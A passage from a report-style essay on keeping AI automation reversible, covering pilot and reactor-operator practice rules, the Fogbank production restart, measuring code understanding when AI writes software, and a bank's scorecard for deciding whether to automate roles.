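This is a problem for offices, since nearly everything a claims clerk or accountant does is a mental task. It also means a manager can't use the skills that last to judge whether someone can still do the whole job, because an accountant who types figures into a spreadsheet as fast as ever may have forgotten which figures belong there.

Time without practice doesn't explain every lapse in skill, however. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared how 24 pilots flew seven simulator scenarios. Eight met the recent-flying rule, eight had been away for 6 to 12 months, and eight had been away for 12 to 24. Knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work together seemed to fade most, while knowledge of particular airports and standard flight profiles lasted. The pilots away longest also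 gathered and combined information slightly less often. But half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away.

With eight pilots in a group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. It also doesn't give a rate of skill decay that an organisation could use in a forecast. Even a good rate for pilots might not help an insurer, because it would depend on the task, how well people first learned it and what they did in the meantime.

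### The two practice floors

A practice floor is a minimum amount of unaided work that a rule requires within a set period. The aviation and nuclear rules come close to this, although both count time on the job more than work without automation. The airline rule appears in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, part of the US government's online collection of federal regulations, and the reactor rule in eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*. As the texts stood in July 2026, they required the following:

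| | Airline pilots | Power reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts |
| Period | The preceding 90 days | Each calendar quarter |
| To return after missing it | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including a simulated engine failure | 40 supervised hours, including a full tour of the plant and shift handovers |

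The minimum recent experience required of airline pilots is very low. The long-haul captains in the European study averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90 days. That is over three times the American minimum, yet a quarter of them flew outside the licensing limits. Pilots may also meet the requirement in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* notes that relief pilots on international flights do this routinely, and that many domestic pilots also did so during the pandemic.

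The airline rule doesn't specify how much of each flight the pilot must fly by hand. By contrast, the charter-flight rule, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, requires takeoffs and landings "as the sole manipulator of the flight controls". An airline pilot could switch on the autopilot soon after every takeoff, leave it on until shortly before landing, and still comply.

Reactor operators must log far more time, 56 or 60 hours a quarter, but their rule has a weakness too. An operator could work the first seven days of January and the last seven of June and meet the minimum in both quarters, with 167 days in between. The airline rule avoids this by counting back 90 days from any date. The reactor rule also counts a quiet shift the same as one with an emergency.

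The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with that last problem through separate training rules. The standard programme in the eCFR lists 27 operations and faults, such as a reactor startup, a loss of electrical power and a failure of an automatic control system. Operators must go through 12 of them every year and the rest every two years, and may use a simulator for those they don't perform at the plant. A plant can use its own programme instead if the NRC approves. Operators must also pass an annual operating test, which samples skills such as controlling the reactor by hand, reading alarms and working in a control-room team. The teamwork part could reveal lost working arrangements like those at Ascension.

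Both rules set out how someone who has lapsed can return, which is their most unusual feature for measuring reversibility. A reactor operator who has dropped below the minimum, but whose qualifications are otherwise current, can return after 40 supervised hours. That is a stated retraining time for a defined job, which none of the organisations in the earlier cases had. The rule requires the same 40 hours however long the operator has been away, and that may not be enough after an absence of years.

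These rules may soon change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed to license control-room staff more flexibly and require less routine record-keeping. The summary of the proposal mentions no change to the minimum number of shifts.

### The count that nobody kept

In 2013 the FAA noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, but it did not set a minimum. According to Gan and Gan, the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found in 2016 that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual skills and was poorly placed to determine how often they flew manually. The FAA therefore could not say whether manual flying had increased since 2013.

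Since then, an FAA-funded study by Lubold and colleagues has tested the thinking skills of 24 pilots. The *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, draws on a survey, so it depends on what pilots say about themselves. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, started with records of 30 million flights over five years and showed that researchers can measure pilots' performance in real flights as well as in simulators. Its stated aim was to replace rules of thumb in designing cockpits, procedures and training.

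None of this is a yearly count of manual flying by US airline pilots, and no such count appears to have been published by late 2026. The obstacle is hardly technical, because flight recorders already log whether the autopilot is on. Similarly, an organisation that uses AI probably has software that records every request to it, but unless somebody counts the work done without AI, a policy of "regular manual practice" can run for years with no evidence that anyone is practising.

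### Counting practice and testing skill

The claims office could adopt this counting method with little effort. Suppose each of the ten remaining clerks had to settle 60 claims a quarter without the AI. At 20 claims a day, that would take each clerk three days, or 30 days of work for the whole office, and cover 600 of the roughly 180,000 claims that arrive in a quarter. But a clerk under pressure will pick the 60 simplest claims, just as a pilot can choose to fly by hand only in clear weather, and the log won't show the difference. Drawing the claims at random would prevent this, though clerks could still settle them carelessly.

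The number 60 is also arbitrary. Gan and Gan would instead derive the minimum from the share of errors that staff must still be able to detect unaided.

A skill test directly measures the ability the organisation cares about, and it can include faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. It takes more staff time, because someone has to write, supervise and mark it while the people taking it are away from their work. Documenting such a system also takes a lot of work. The NRC estimates that its operator-licensing rules require 171,299 hours of reporting and record-keeping a year from 94 respondents, which is about 1,800 hours each, or roughly one full-time employee. That figure covers licence applications as well as tests, but it doesn't include the time operators spend practising.

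People can also rehearse for a test. If the same four faults come up every year, staff will learn those four, which would explain why practice with instrument faults did not help the 747 pilots. Reactor plants normally write and run their own yearly tests, so they have some reason to make them easy enough to pass. The NRC can run the test itself, and its rules forbid anything that would compromise a test, whether intended or not. People sometimes break such rules, as US nuclear missile crews did when they cheated on their tests.

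Tests and practice logs each catch some problems that the other misses. A log can show that someone with a good test score hasn't practised for a year and may have crammed for a week before the test. If scores fall even though the log is full, people are probably practising the wrong things. If an organisation can afford only one method, testing is the better choice, because the captains' landings show that people can easily exceed a minimum practice requirement and still fail. It could save money by testing a random sample of staff each year.

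Even in these professions, decades of testing may not produce a long record of comparable scores. A plant has to keep an operator's test results only until the NRC renews the licence, which lasts six years. Tests also change as plants and aircraft do. For some licensing exercises, a simulator must match the reactor's most recent load of fuel, which keeps the exercise realistic but makes it harder to compare scores from different years. An organisation that wants to detect a slow decline in skill would have to keep scores for longer than these rules require and repeat some test items unchanged.

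### What office work lacks

Licences did much to make these systems last. A pilot or reactor operator who does not meet the minimum is not allowed to work, so neither they nor their employer can quietly drop the practice in a busy year. Most office staff have no such licence, and no rule required AccComp's accountants to prepare any reports without their program.

Pilots and operators also have standard tasks. An approach to a runway has a correct path, and an instrument can record how far each pilot strays from it in the same way in 2014 and 2026. Some office work also has right answers, such as the fixed-asset figures at AccComp, even if the tax rules behind them changed from time to time. For work such as writing legal advice or designing software, experts may disagree about which of two results is better, and the standard may rise once everyone has AI.

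Simulators are the easiest of these conditions to replace. A pilot needs one because nobody would disable the instruments on a real flight, but a claims clerk can work through closed claims whose outcomes the insurer already knows. Closed claims become outdated as policies and fraud methods change, and they don't reproduce the pressure of a full queue, but they are still far cheaper than anything available to an airline.

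Aviation also keeps enough qualified people to take over when automation fails, while offices usually lose them as soon as they automate. Computers replaced navigators and flight engineers, but every airliner still carries pilots who can fly it if the autopilot fails. A practice floor could keep the claims office's ten remaining clerks as well practiced as pilots, but the office would still be short the forty clerks who left.

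## Documents without know-how: the nuclear weapon material Fogbank

When the forty clerks left the claims office, their manuals stayed behind, and the insurer may be counting on new clerks to learn the work from them. The United States government once had to rebuild a production process largely from documents, for Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, which the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. The case didn't involve AI, but it is one of the few in which outside auditors have examined an attempt to restart work after the people who knew how to do it had gone.

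### Relearning the process

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Production ended in the 1990s. By 2000, almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant for test batches remained. That year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish old W76 warheads.

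The NNSA saw the danger and planned three protections. It would build the new plant early enough to leave two years for practice, make test batches in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider developing a substitute material. It carried out none of these properly. It dropped the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency's review of an earlier warhead programme lists "we did it before so we can do it again" among the assumptions that often prove wrong.

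| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | NNSA decides to restart production and drops the idea of a substitute |
| 2003 | Pilot plant work stops because money goes to other weapons; it resumes in 2004 |
| March 2005 | Planned opening of the new plant, which opens about a year late |
| March 2007 | Final batches prove faulty; NNSA starts a crash programme and revives the substitute |
| September 2007 | Original date for the first refurbished warhead |
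| Spring 2008 | NNSA begins producing usable Fogbank |
| September 2008 | First refurbished warhead |

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, explained the fault in a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. As TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts it, staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original and the material needed one of the old impurities to work as intended. Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, adds that newer cleaning steps had removed that impurity. The original makers had not known that it mattered, so they had no reason to record it. The NNSA had to change the process to make the new Fogbank as impure as the original.

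### What the recovery cost

GAO puts the delay to the first warhead at one year and the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on the substitute, which the NNSA later said it did not need. The other $24 million, slightly more than the production fix, kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, partly to maintain its technicians' skills while they waited.

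Like the Pentagon's missed deadlines, both headline figures measure only the overrun against a plan, so they understate the full time and cost of the recovery. It took about eight years to get from the decision to restart in 2000 to usable Fogbank in 2008, though some of that time was slack because the first warhead was not due until 2007. The $69 million excludes the planned cost of the new plant and of the early pilot work.

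Such costs are also hard to track over the years. The NNSA's estimate for the whole W76 programme was $2.1 billion in 2004, $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006. Both the number of warheads to refurbish and the accounting changed. In 2005 the agency included overheads such as a share of the forklift operators' pay, and the next year it took them out. A yearly estimate of the cost to revert would need to include the same kinds of costs every year.

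It is debatable how much of the trouble came from lost knowledge. GAO notes that the new plant's late opening matches the programme's delay almost exactly. A 2009 commentary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and concludes that the work only needed some emphasis. Both groups had a stake in the question because supporters of new warheads were citing Fogbank as proof that the country could not maintain its old ones.

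Management explains a lot, but its effects can't be fully separated from those of lost knowledge. The plant's late opening did damage because it halved the time for relearning how to make Fogbank. The plant was also the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO says this lack of recent construction experience raised the risk of problems.

In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA says that it never forgot the recipe, although the retirements complicated the work. That may be true in a narrow sense, but the agency could have had a recipe, followed it correctly and still produced a material that didn't work.

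### Tacit knowledge and the uninvention of the bomb

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi had predicted this kind of trouble in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that making such weapons depends on knowledge embodied in people. If design work stops and no new generation learns it, the knowledge is lost, and anyone who wants it back must partly reinvent it. Their definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes both knowledge that nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody can put into words. An organisation can reduce the first kind by writing more down, but the second has to be passed on through practice and teaching.

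Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mostly historical. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts how a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union made copying the bomb a top priority, yet took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union was also rebuilding after the war and had to create an industry to produce the plutonium.

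A better comparison is Livermore, the second weapons laboratory that the United States government opened in 1952. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two tests still failed. However, they had chosen very different designs, which might have failed even if the designers had been experienced. Dennis's example from civilian physics avoids this problem. In the 1930s, laboratories trying to copy the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed unless they could get one of its inventor's students, even though his group at Berkeley had published many papers about it.

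Fogbank is a slightly odd example of lost tacit knowledge because the workers' routine preserved an impurity that nobody knew was important until the 2000s. GAO does describe something like tacit knowledge, since work in the pilot plant revealed that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product. But even if the NNSA had interviewed every retiring worker for a month, none of them could have told it that the impurity mattered. Continued practice can preserve things like this without anyone knowing. A team that kept making one small batch a year would probably have noticed when a new cleaning step spoiled the result, and would have had only that one change to investigate.

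### Lost techniques usually come back

The obvious objection is that the NNSA succeeded in making Fogbank again. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that people can rebuild anything they once built from scratch, and that the second time would be "vastly easier" because everyone knows it is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi had claimed only that weapons could be uninvented in a "qualified" sense. Dennis takes a middle position, arguing that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but leads to more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait.

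That seems right for most work, so it is more useful to ask how long know-how would take to recover than whether it is "lost". Recovering it may even bring a benefit. Historic Mysteries reports that the new team could control Fogbank's quality better than the original makers because it knew about the impurity.

But an ordinary company should be careful about taking comfort from Fogbank's recovery. The NNSA could draw on several national laboratories and spend eight years on the problem, while a company whose customers are leaving may have to give up after a few months. Knowing that Fogbank could be made did not help the NNSA find the impurity, and mainly made the agency overconfident about going without a substitute.

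People who want disarmament to last want recovery to be slow, so their plans are a useful guide to what an organisation should avoid if it wants to keep its options open. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of its materials, skills and institutions. At Y-12, the staff, production lines and practice were all gone within about a decade. Records would have cost the least to keep, but the agency had few of them.

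Know-how can sometimes disappear safely because a machine makes it unnecessary. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories with a technician who had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it.

### Why counting documents fails

The easiest way to measure retained know-how is to count documents. An organisation might report the share of tasks with a written procedure and the share of procedures reviewed in the past year. These figures have some value. A task with no written procedure is clearly a risk, and GAO's finding that the NNSA kept few records was a warning.

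A high count is much weaker evidence than a low one. Even if Fogbank's records had been up to date and included every detail the makers knew about, they would still have lacked the important one. A count also doesn't show whether a stranger could follow a procedure or whether it makes sense only to the person who wrote it.

Document counts are also easy to game. A manager can open forty procedures, change nothing and mark them all as reviewed in an afternoon. With AI, a firm can produce a manual for every task in a day, and the manuals may be fluent and well organised even if they are wrong. On some scorecards, such as one bank protocol, managers rate how much tacit knowledge a job involves, but the rating is only an opinion until somebody tries to do the job without the people who know it.

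### The newcomer test

A stronger measure is to give the documents to someone who has never done the task and see whether they can do it. The newcomer should have the general training a real replacement would have, such as a qualification in insurance, but no help from experienced staff or the AI. The claims office could run this test on closed claims.

The manuals can still be useful even if a newcomer fails on the first day. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that even an experienced scientist may need a long period of trial and error to repeat an unfamiliar procedure. The test should therefore record how many attempts the newcomer needs to reach the required standard, or whether they stop improving before reaching it.

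A comparison group makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose the insurer tests eight newcomers on 25 closed claims each. Four have only the manuals, and the other four can also question one of the ten experienced clerks.

| Group | Claims settled correctly |
|---|---|
| Newcomers with manuals only | 60% |
| Newcomers with manuals and an experienced clerk | 85% |
| Experienced clerks | 95% |

In this example, 25 percentage points depend on knowledge that is only in the clerks' heads or that newcomers couldn't find in the manuals. If the clerks left, the insurer should plan for a starting level of 60% rather than 85%. With only four people in each group, the office would need to combine several years of results.

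Each question a newcomer asks is also useful, because it reveals a gap in the manual. After a few rounds of filling these gaps, the remaining failures should come mostly from skills that writing can't teach. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now describes preserving weapons knowledge and teaching it as separate activities, which is sensible if neither can replace the other.

The test suits long-term tracking unusually well. Newcomers have never seen the claims, so the insurer can use the same 25 every year, as long as the answers don't leak and the claims stay relevant. New recruits can take the test in their first week, before anyone trains them. An office that has stopped hiring would have to borrow people from other departments.

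To catch a problem like Fogbank's, though, the test must use today's materials and check whether the result works. Preserved ingredients from the 1980s might have contained the impurity and hidden the problem. Pure Fogbank might also have passed an inspection against written requirements that did not mention the impurity. Similarly, an office test should use current forms, software and contacts, and someone should check the outcome as well as the steps.

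Managers could still cheat by choosing a "newcomer" who did the same job at a rival, coaching the newcomer beforehand, or writing the test answers into the manual. Someone outside the department should therefore choose both the newcomers and the test cases.

### Software that a model wrote

A column published by Microsoft (2016) compared Fogbank with ageing software, whose owners often depend on a few people who remember why it works as it does. Its example was the turn of the century, when firms needed programmers close to retirement to repair billions of lines of mostly forgotten code. Programmers measure this risk with the truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave before nobody understood most of the code.

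For example, three developers maintain a program of ten files:

| Number of files | Who understands them |
|---|---|
| 4 | Ana only |
| 3 | Ana and Ben |
| 2 | Ben only |
| 1 | Chloe only |

If Ana leaves, nobody understands four of the ten files, which is less than half. If Ben leaves too, the number rises to nine, so the truck factor is 2.

Asking everyone what they understand is slow, so a team would normally estimate the truck factor from the program's change history, assuming that people understand the code they wrote. That assumption fails when AI writes the code. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

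Now suppose a model rewrites the seven files that Ana understands, and the developers approve its work after a quick look. The truck factor has three possible values, depending on how the team counts:

- If the history lists the changes under the names of the developers who had those files before, the truck factor is still 2.
- If it lists the model as the author and the team counts the model as a member, the truck factor is 1, because withdrawing the model leaves seven files that nobody understands.
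- If the team counts only people who understand the code now, the truck factor is 0. Nobody has to leave, because more than half of the program is already a mystery to everyone.

Zero is the right figure if the organisation wants people to be able to take the work back, but it is too low if the organisation wants to move the work to another AI supplier, whose model could read the files and continue. That model could also explain the code to Ana, which would speed up a return to human work as long as she still had access to the model. But it could only guess at reasons that nobody recorded, such as why a payment limit is $9,000 and not $10,000.

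Research from 2025 and 2026, including Shen and Tamkin's experiment with software engineers, gives some reason to doubt that people can understand code just by approving it. Rohde describes a related problem, "capability masking", in which managers see plausible output and conclude that the organisation still has the ability behind it. Rohde's paper synthesises other people's work and does not measure how common this is.

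It also draws on METR's 2025 experiment with experienced developers, who accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to make major changes to its code. They complained that the AI missed unwritten requirements, such as keeping a new version compatible with older ones. The problem with Fogbank was similar. A model or a new employee may remove an odd line of code that looks like a mistake before anyone finds out that another program relies on it.

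The models in that experiment are now far out of date, but better models don't necessarily preserve developers' understanding of their software. Developers who reject more than half of an AI's suggestions have to read them, but they have less reason to if they can safely accept nearly all of them. AccComp's accountants similarly stopped checking a program that was almost always right. Neither experiment followed a team long enough to show whether its understanding of its own software declined.

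A team could find out by applying the newcomer test to its code. It would draw files at random, plant a known fault in a copy of each, and ask the listed owner to find and repair it without AI. The files that owners can repair would count as understood, and the team would calculate its truck factor from those. With 50 files, the estimated share of understood code would have a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a team that understands most of its program from one that understands a third. The team should test its most important files separately, because a random sample could easily miss them, including, for example, the file that handles payments.

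This would also stop the simplest way of gaming the truck factor. If every developer makes a one-line change to every file, the change history may make it look as if they all know the whole program, but their score on the planted faults would stay the same.

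## A bank's scorecard for automation decisions: the Santander protocol

Testing newcomers and planting faults in files takes staff time, and a questionnaire takes much less. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, July 2026) presents a detailed one from Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group. The protocol scores a job role before an organisation automates it. It is research, not bank policy, and the roles scored in the paper are stylised examples.

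An advantage of this protocol is that the assessor has to ask about the work while the people who do it are still there. AccComp's managers switched the program off before they learned what their accountants didn't know.

### Five gates and a composite score

The assessor takes a role through five gates in order and stops at the first one the role fails. If the role passes all five, the assessor then checks its combined score.

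| Gate | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | Preserve: people keep the work |
| Tacit-knowledge erosion | Score below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Resilience reduction | Score below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Regulatory exposure | Score below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Loss of social capital, such as customers' trust | Score below 0.70 | Augment: AI assists and a person decides |
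| Composite of the four risk scores | Score below 0.60 | Hybrid |

The composite is a weighted average:

composite = 0.30 × tacit knowledge + 0.25 × resilience + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × social capital

The composite has a lower limit than the individual gates because a role can have several moderate risks and no severe one. A role that scores 0.65 on all four risks passes every gate, but its composite is also 0.65, so a person must supervise the AI. The paper's invoice-entry role scores 0.00, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.13, which gives a composite of 0.10, so the organisation can automate it.

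Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set the weights and limits by agreement among experts at the lab. They have begun to compare the protocol's outcomes with past automation decisions but have no results yet, so nobody knows whether a role that scores 0.75 is harder to take back than one that scores 0.65.

### What goes into the scores

Each risk score combines three parts, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more risk.

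tacit-knowledge erosion = 0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

Here *κ* (codifiability) is how far rules and documents can capture the role's judgement. *IR* (irreversibility) depends on the experience and training the role requires and on whether only a few people have the knowledge. *CM* (criticality) depends on how much damage an error would do and how many other tasks rely on the role.

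resilience reduction = 0.35 × *RC* + 0.35 × *AD* + 0.30 × *CR*

*RC* (recovery) depends on whether a manual backup exists and how long the work can stop. *AD* (adversarial) depends on whether the role detects new kinds of threat and the share of cases that go to a person for a decision. *CR* (correlation) is the number of automated systems that depend on the role, divided by five and capped at 1.

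regulatory exposure = 0.4 × *CQ* + 0.4 × *JU* + 0.2 × *RV*

*CQ* (consequentiality) reflects the effect on customers, *JU* (jurisdiction) reflects the legal setting, and *RV* (reversal) is the estimated cost of bringing human oversight back.

The paper calculates the regulatory exposure of a British loan-approval role. The role affects customers directly (0.8), involves credit decisions (1.0) and handles sensitive data (0.6). Weighted at 40%, 40% and 20%, these scores sum to 0.84, the highest possible value, so *CQ* is 1.000.

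For *JU*, three bodies audit the role (1.0), the law requires human review (1.0) and regulators have imposed sanctions in similar cases (0.8). With weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, the result is 0.94, and the multiplier for the United Kingdom, 1.1, raises it to 1.034. Since the possible values run from 0.048 to 1.128, the rescaled figure is

*JU* = (1.034 − 0.048) / (1.128 − 0.048) = 0.913

Bringing human oversight back would cost an estimated €200,000. The protocol divides this by €500,000, so *RV* is 0.400. The score is then

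regulatory exposure = 0.4 × 1.000 + 0.4 × 0.913 + 0.2 × 0.400 = 0.845

This is above 0.70. If the role has passed the earlier gates, the outcome is hybrid, meaning the AI handles the loan applications while a person supervises.

### A record that others can check

Anyone who doubts the 0.845 figure can redo the arithmetic and dispute a particular entry. This improves on the EU's register of IT suppliers, where each firm decides what counts as "easy" when taking a service back. The protocol's form has 40 fields, 29 of which feed the gates, and the same entries always produce the same decision. A language model may be used to help split a process into tasks or explain a decision afterwards, but not for scoring. Someone must date and sign every change to a weight or limit.

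The saved entries would help the bank compare scores over many years. If it changes its weights in 2030, it can recalculate the 2026 scores with the new ones. This would avoid the confusion in the cost estimates for the W76 warhead, where the accounting changed from year to year. But assessors stop at the first failed gate, so some roles will be missing some of the four risk scores. An organisation that wants a continuous record should calculate all four every time.

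The protocol also schedules re-evaluation of automated roles every quarter and of preserved roles every year. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues plan to add projections one, three and five years ahead, using a fixed yearly change for each risk. Regulatory exposure would rise by 0.05 a year and tacit-knowledge erosion by 0.03, while resilience risk would fall by 0.02 and social capital would stay the same. A role with a regulatory score of 0.62 today would reach 0.77 in three years, so the organisation could automate it now but would have to reassess it by then. The projected score would pass 0.70 after only about 19 months, so the quarterly reviews matter more than the three-year reassessment.

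These yearly rates are also expert judgements. The projected fall in resilience risk assumes that AI becomes more reliable and that organisations maintain their manual fallbacks, although better AI can leave an organisation less able to do the work manually. A fixed rate gives the same forecast for a department that practises every month and one that has stopped practising. The projection can therefore help decide when to test people, but it can't replace the test.

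### How little the cost of reversal counts

Of the protocol's entries, reversal cost is the closest to cost to revert, but it has little influence on the composite. It makes up 20% of regulatory exposure, which makes up 30% of the composite, so it can add at most 0.06. It matters more at the regulatory gate, where it can add up to 0.20 and decide a borderline case. But a role with no other regulatory risk can't score more than 0.20 there, however expensive the reversal would be.

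The cap of €500,000 is low for a large organisation. The claims office would need 420 clerk-months of training to return to 3,000 claims a day. At €3,000 per clerk-month, the training would cost €1.26 million before counting the backlog, yet this reversal would get the same score as one costing €500,000. If the cost rose to €5 million over ten years, the yearly scores would not change.

The entry also covers only the cost of restoring human *oversight*. Hiring two people to check an AI's decisions is far cheaper than hiring enough people to make those decisions.

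The form has no entry for time to revert, although it collects some of the information needed to estimate it. Doubling the training time at the claims office from three months to six would add three months to its recovery, but less than 0.02 to its score for tacit-knowledge erosion. The number of employees counts only towards social capital, together with morale. The claims office's main problem is the number of trained staff relative to the volume of work they would have to take back, but no formula compares the two.

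### Two assessors and one role

One of the paper's examples is a role that sorts through faults when an organisation's software breaks. It has no manual fallback, the work can stop for only an hour, and five automated systems depend on it. The role scores 0.82 for resilience reduction, so people keep the work.

Suppose a second assessor wants to automate the process. She finds an old manual procedure in a shared folder and records that a backup exists. She also counts two closely linked systems as one.

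| | Honest assessor | Motivated assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Manual backup exists | No | Yes |
| Tolerable downtime | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Dependent automated systems | 5 | 4 |
| Recovery, *RC* | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial, *AD* (implied by the published total) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation, *CR* | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Resilience reduction | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Result | Preserve | Passes the gate |

She could defend both entries in a meeting. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues report that the decision to preserve this role would hold if the limit rose by 17%, but that test doesn't vary the entries. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how closely two assessors would agree on the entries, several of which are ratings from 1 to 5.

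Other entries can affect the result just as much. If the assessor of the British loan role recorded that the law does not require human review, regulatory exposure would fall from 0.845 to 0.68 and the role would pass that gate. A lawyer could catch this quite easily. The documentation rating is harder to challenge, and raising it from 1 to 5 lowers tacit-knowledge erosion by about 0.11. The paper's senior architecture role, in which experts approve major software designs, fails the tacit-knowledge gate by only 0.10, so that change would let it pass. A department could claim the higher rating with AI-written manuals that no newcomer could work from.

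An accurate answer can also lower a score that it should probably raise. If an assessor records that a role detects new kinds of threat, the role's resilience risk falls by 0.17, although the organisation would surely miss a team that catches such threats. This may be an error in the formula, or the entry may be meant to describe the AI that takes over the role.

### What banks did with an earlier self-reported score

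Banking regulation offers some evidence on whether assessors would skew their entries. From 2007, new rules let large German banks use their own estimates of borrowers' default risk to set how much capital they had to hold, and lower estimates reduced the requirement. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years some estimates affected the requirement and others did not.

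In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' estimates of the same firm's default risk in the same year. The reported risk was 22% to 29% lower when the estimate helped to set the capital requirement. Banks charged similar or higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the risk was no lower. The gap was widest where underreporting saved the most capital. Regulators had approved the banks' risk models beforehand, so explicit formulas and official approval did not prevent the bias.

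*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared reports from 15 banks in the United States on large loans that several banks shared. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan. A bank can influence its risk estimates without entering false numbers, because it chooses the model and the data.

Reversibility scores would probably be easier to distort than default estimates. Borrowers regularly default, so a regulator can eventually compare the estimates with actual defaults. An organisation may never withdraw its AI, so a false record of a manual backup may never be exposed. There is no evidence that anyone at Santander has misreported a score, but its managers would have an incentive to favour automation because the bank aims to generate more than €1 billion in business value from AI between 2026 and 2028, partly by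 cutting costs (Santander, 2026).

A self-reported total can also be badly wrong. In January 2021 the American defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 for cybersecurity on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, a difference of nearly 80% of the scale. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025), the company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The case came from a whistleblower's lawsuit and is probably extreme, but for more than two years officials who saw only the total could not tell that it was wrong.

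Rodríguez Arias and colleagues plan to have two people score the same roles and measure how often they agree. That would catch careless scoring, but two managers with the same savings target may make the same generous entries. The German comparison suggests that an organisation could do better by having assessors from another division, with no stake in the decision, rescore a random sample of roles. If the original scores are consistently lower than the assessors' scores, the organisation should stop trusting the original ones.

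### Automation debt

A bank can automate one small task after another, with good reason each time, until people no longer do any part of the process. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call this build-up *automation debt* and measure it as

*ρ* = minutes of work in automated steps / minutes of work in all steps

An organisation gets a warning when *ρ* reaches 0.80, unless the law requires human involvement in at least one step. For example, a loan process might have five steps of equal length: digitising documents, verifying identity, checking credit records, scoring the application and preparing the offer. If AI does all five, *ρ* is 1.00 and the organisation gets a warning. If the law requires a person to supervise the scoring, *ρ* falls to 0.80, which still meets the threshold, but the legal requirement prevents the warning.

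The formula for *ρ* measures adoption, although the paper describes it as showing "how much of a process an organisation can no longer operate manually". A department that still practises all its work by hand therefore gets the same score as an equally automated one that has dismissed everyone. *ρ* is still useful as a prompt to look at the whole process, because scoring each role separately would miss how automation builds up across roles.

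The exception for legally required review is hard to justify if the aim is to keep a deployment reversible. A clerk at the claims office needs 24 minutes to settle a claim by hand. Suppose AI does 23 minutes of that work and the law requires a person to spend the last minute approving the result. *ρ* is then 0.96, but the exception prevents a warning. At 3,000 claims a day, approvals would take 50 hours, the full working day of more than six of the ten clerks, and the clerks would never settle a claim themselves. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues reduce this problem somewhat by calculating *ρ* for each branch of a process as well as for the whole, so a fully automated branch can still cause a warning if the required step is in another branch.

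Hybrid steps create a larger gap because they do not count as automated, even though AI does the work and people only supervise. If every step were hybrid, *ρ* would be zero. AccComp's accountants were in much the same position when they lost their skill.

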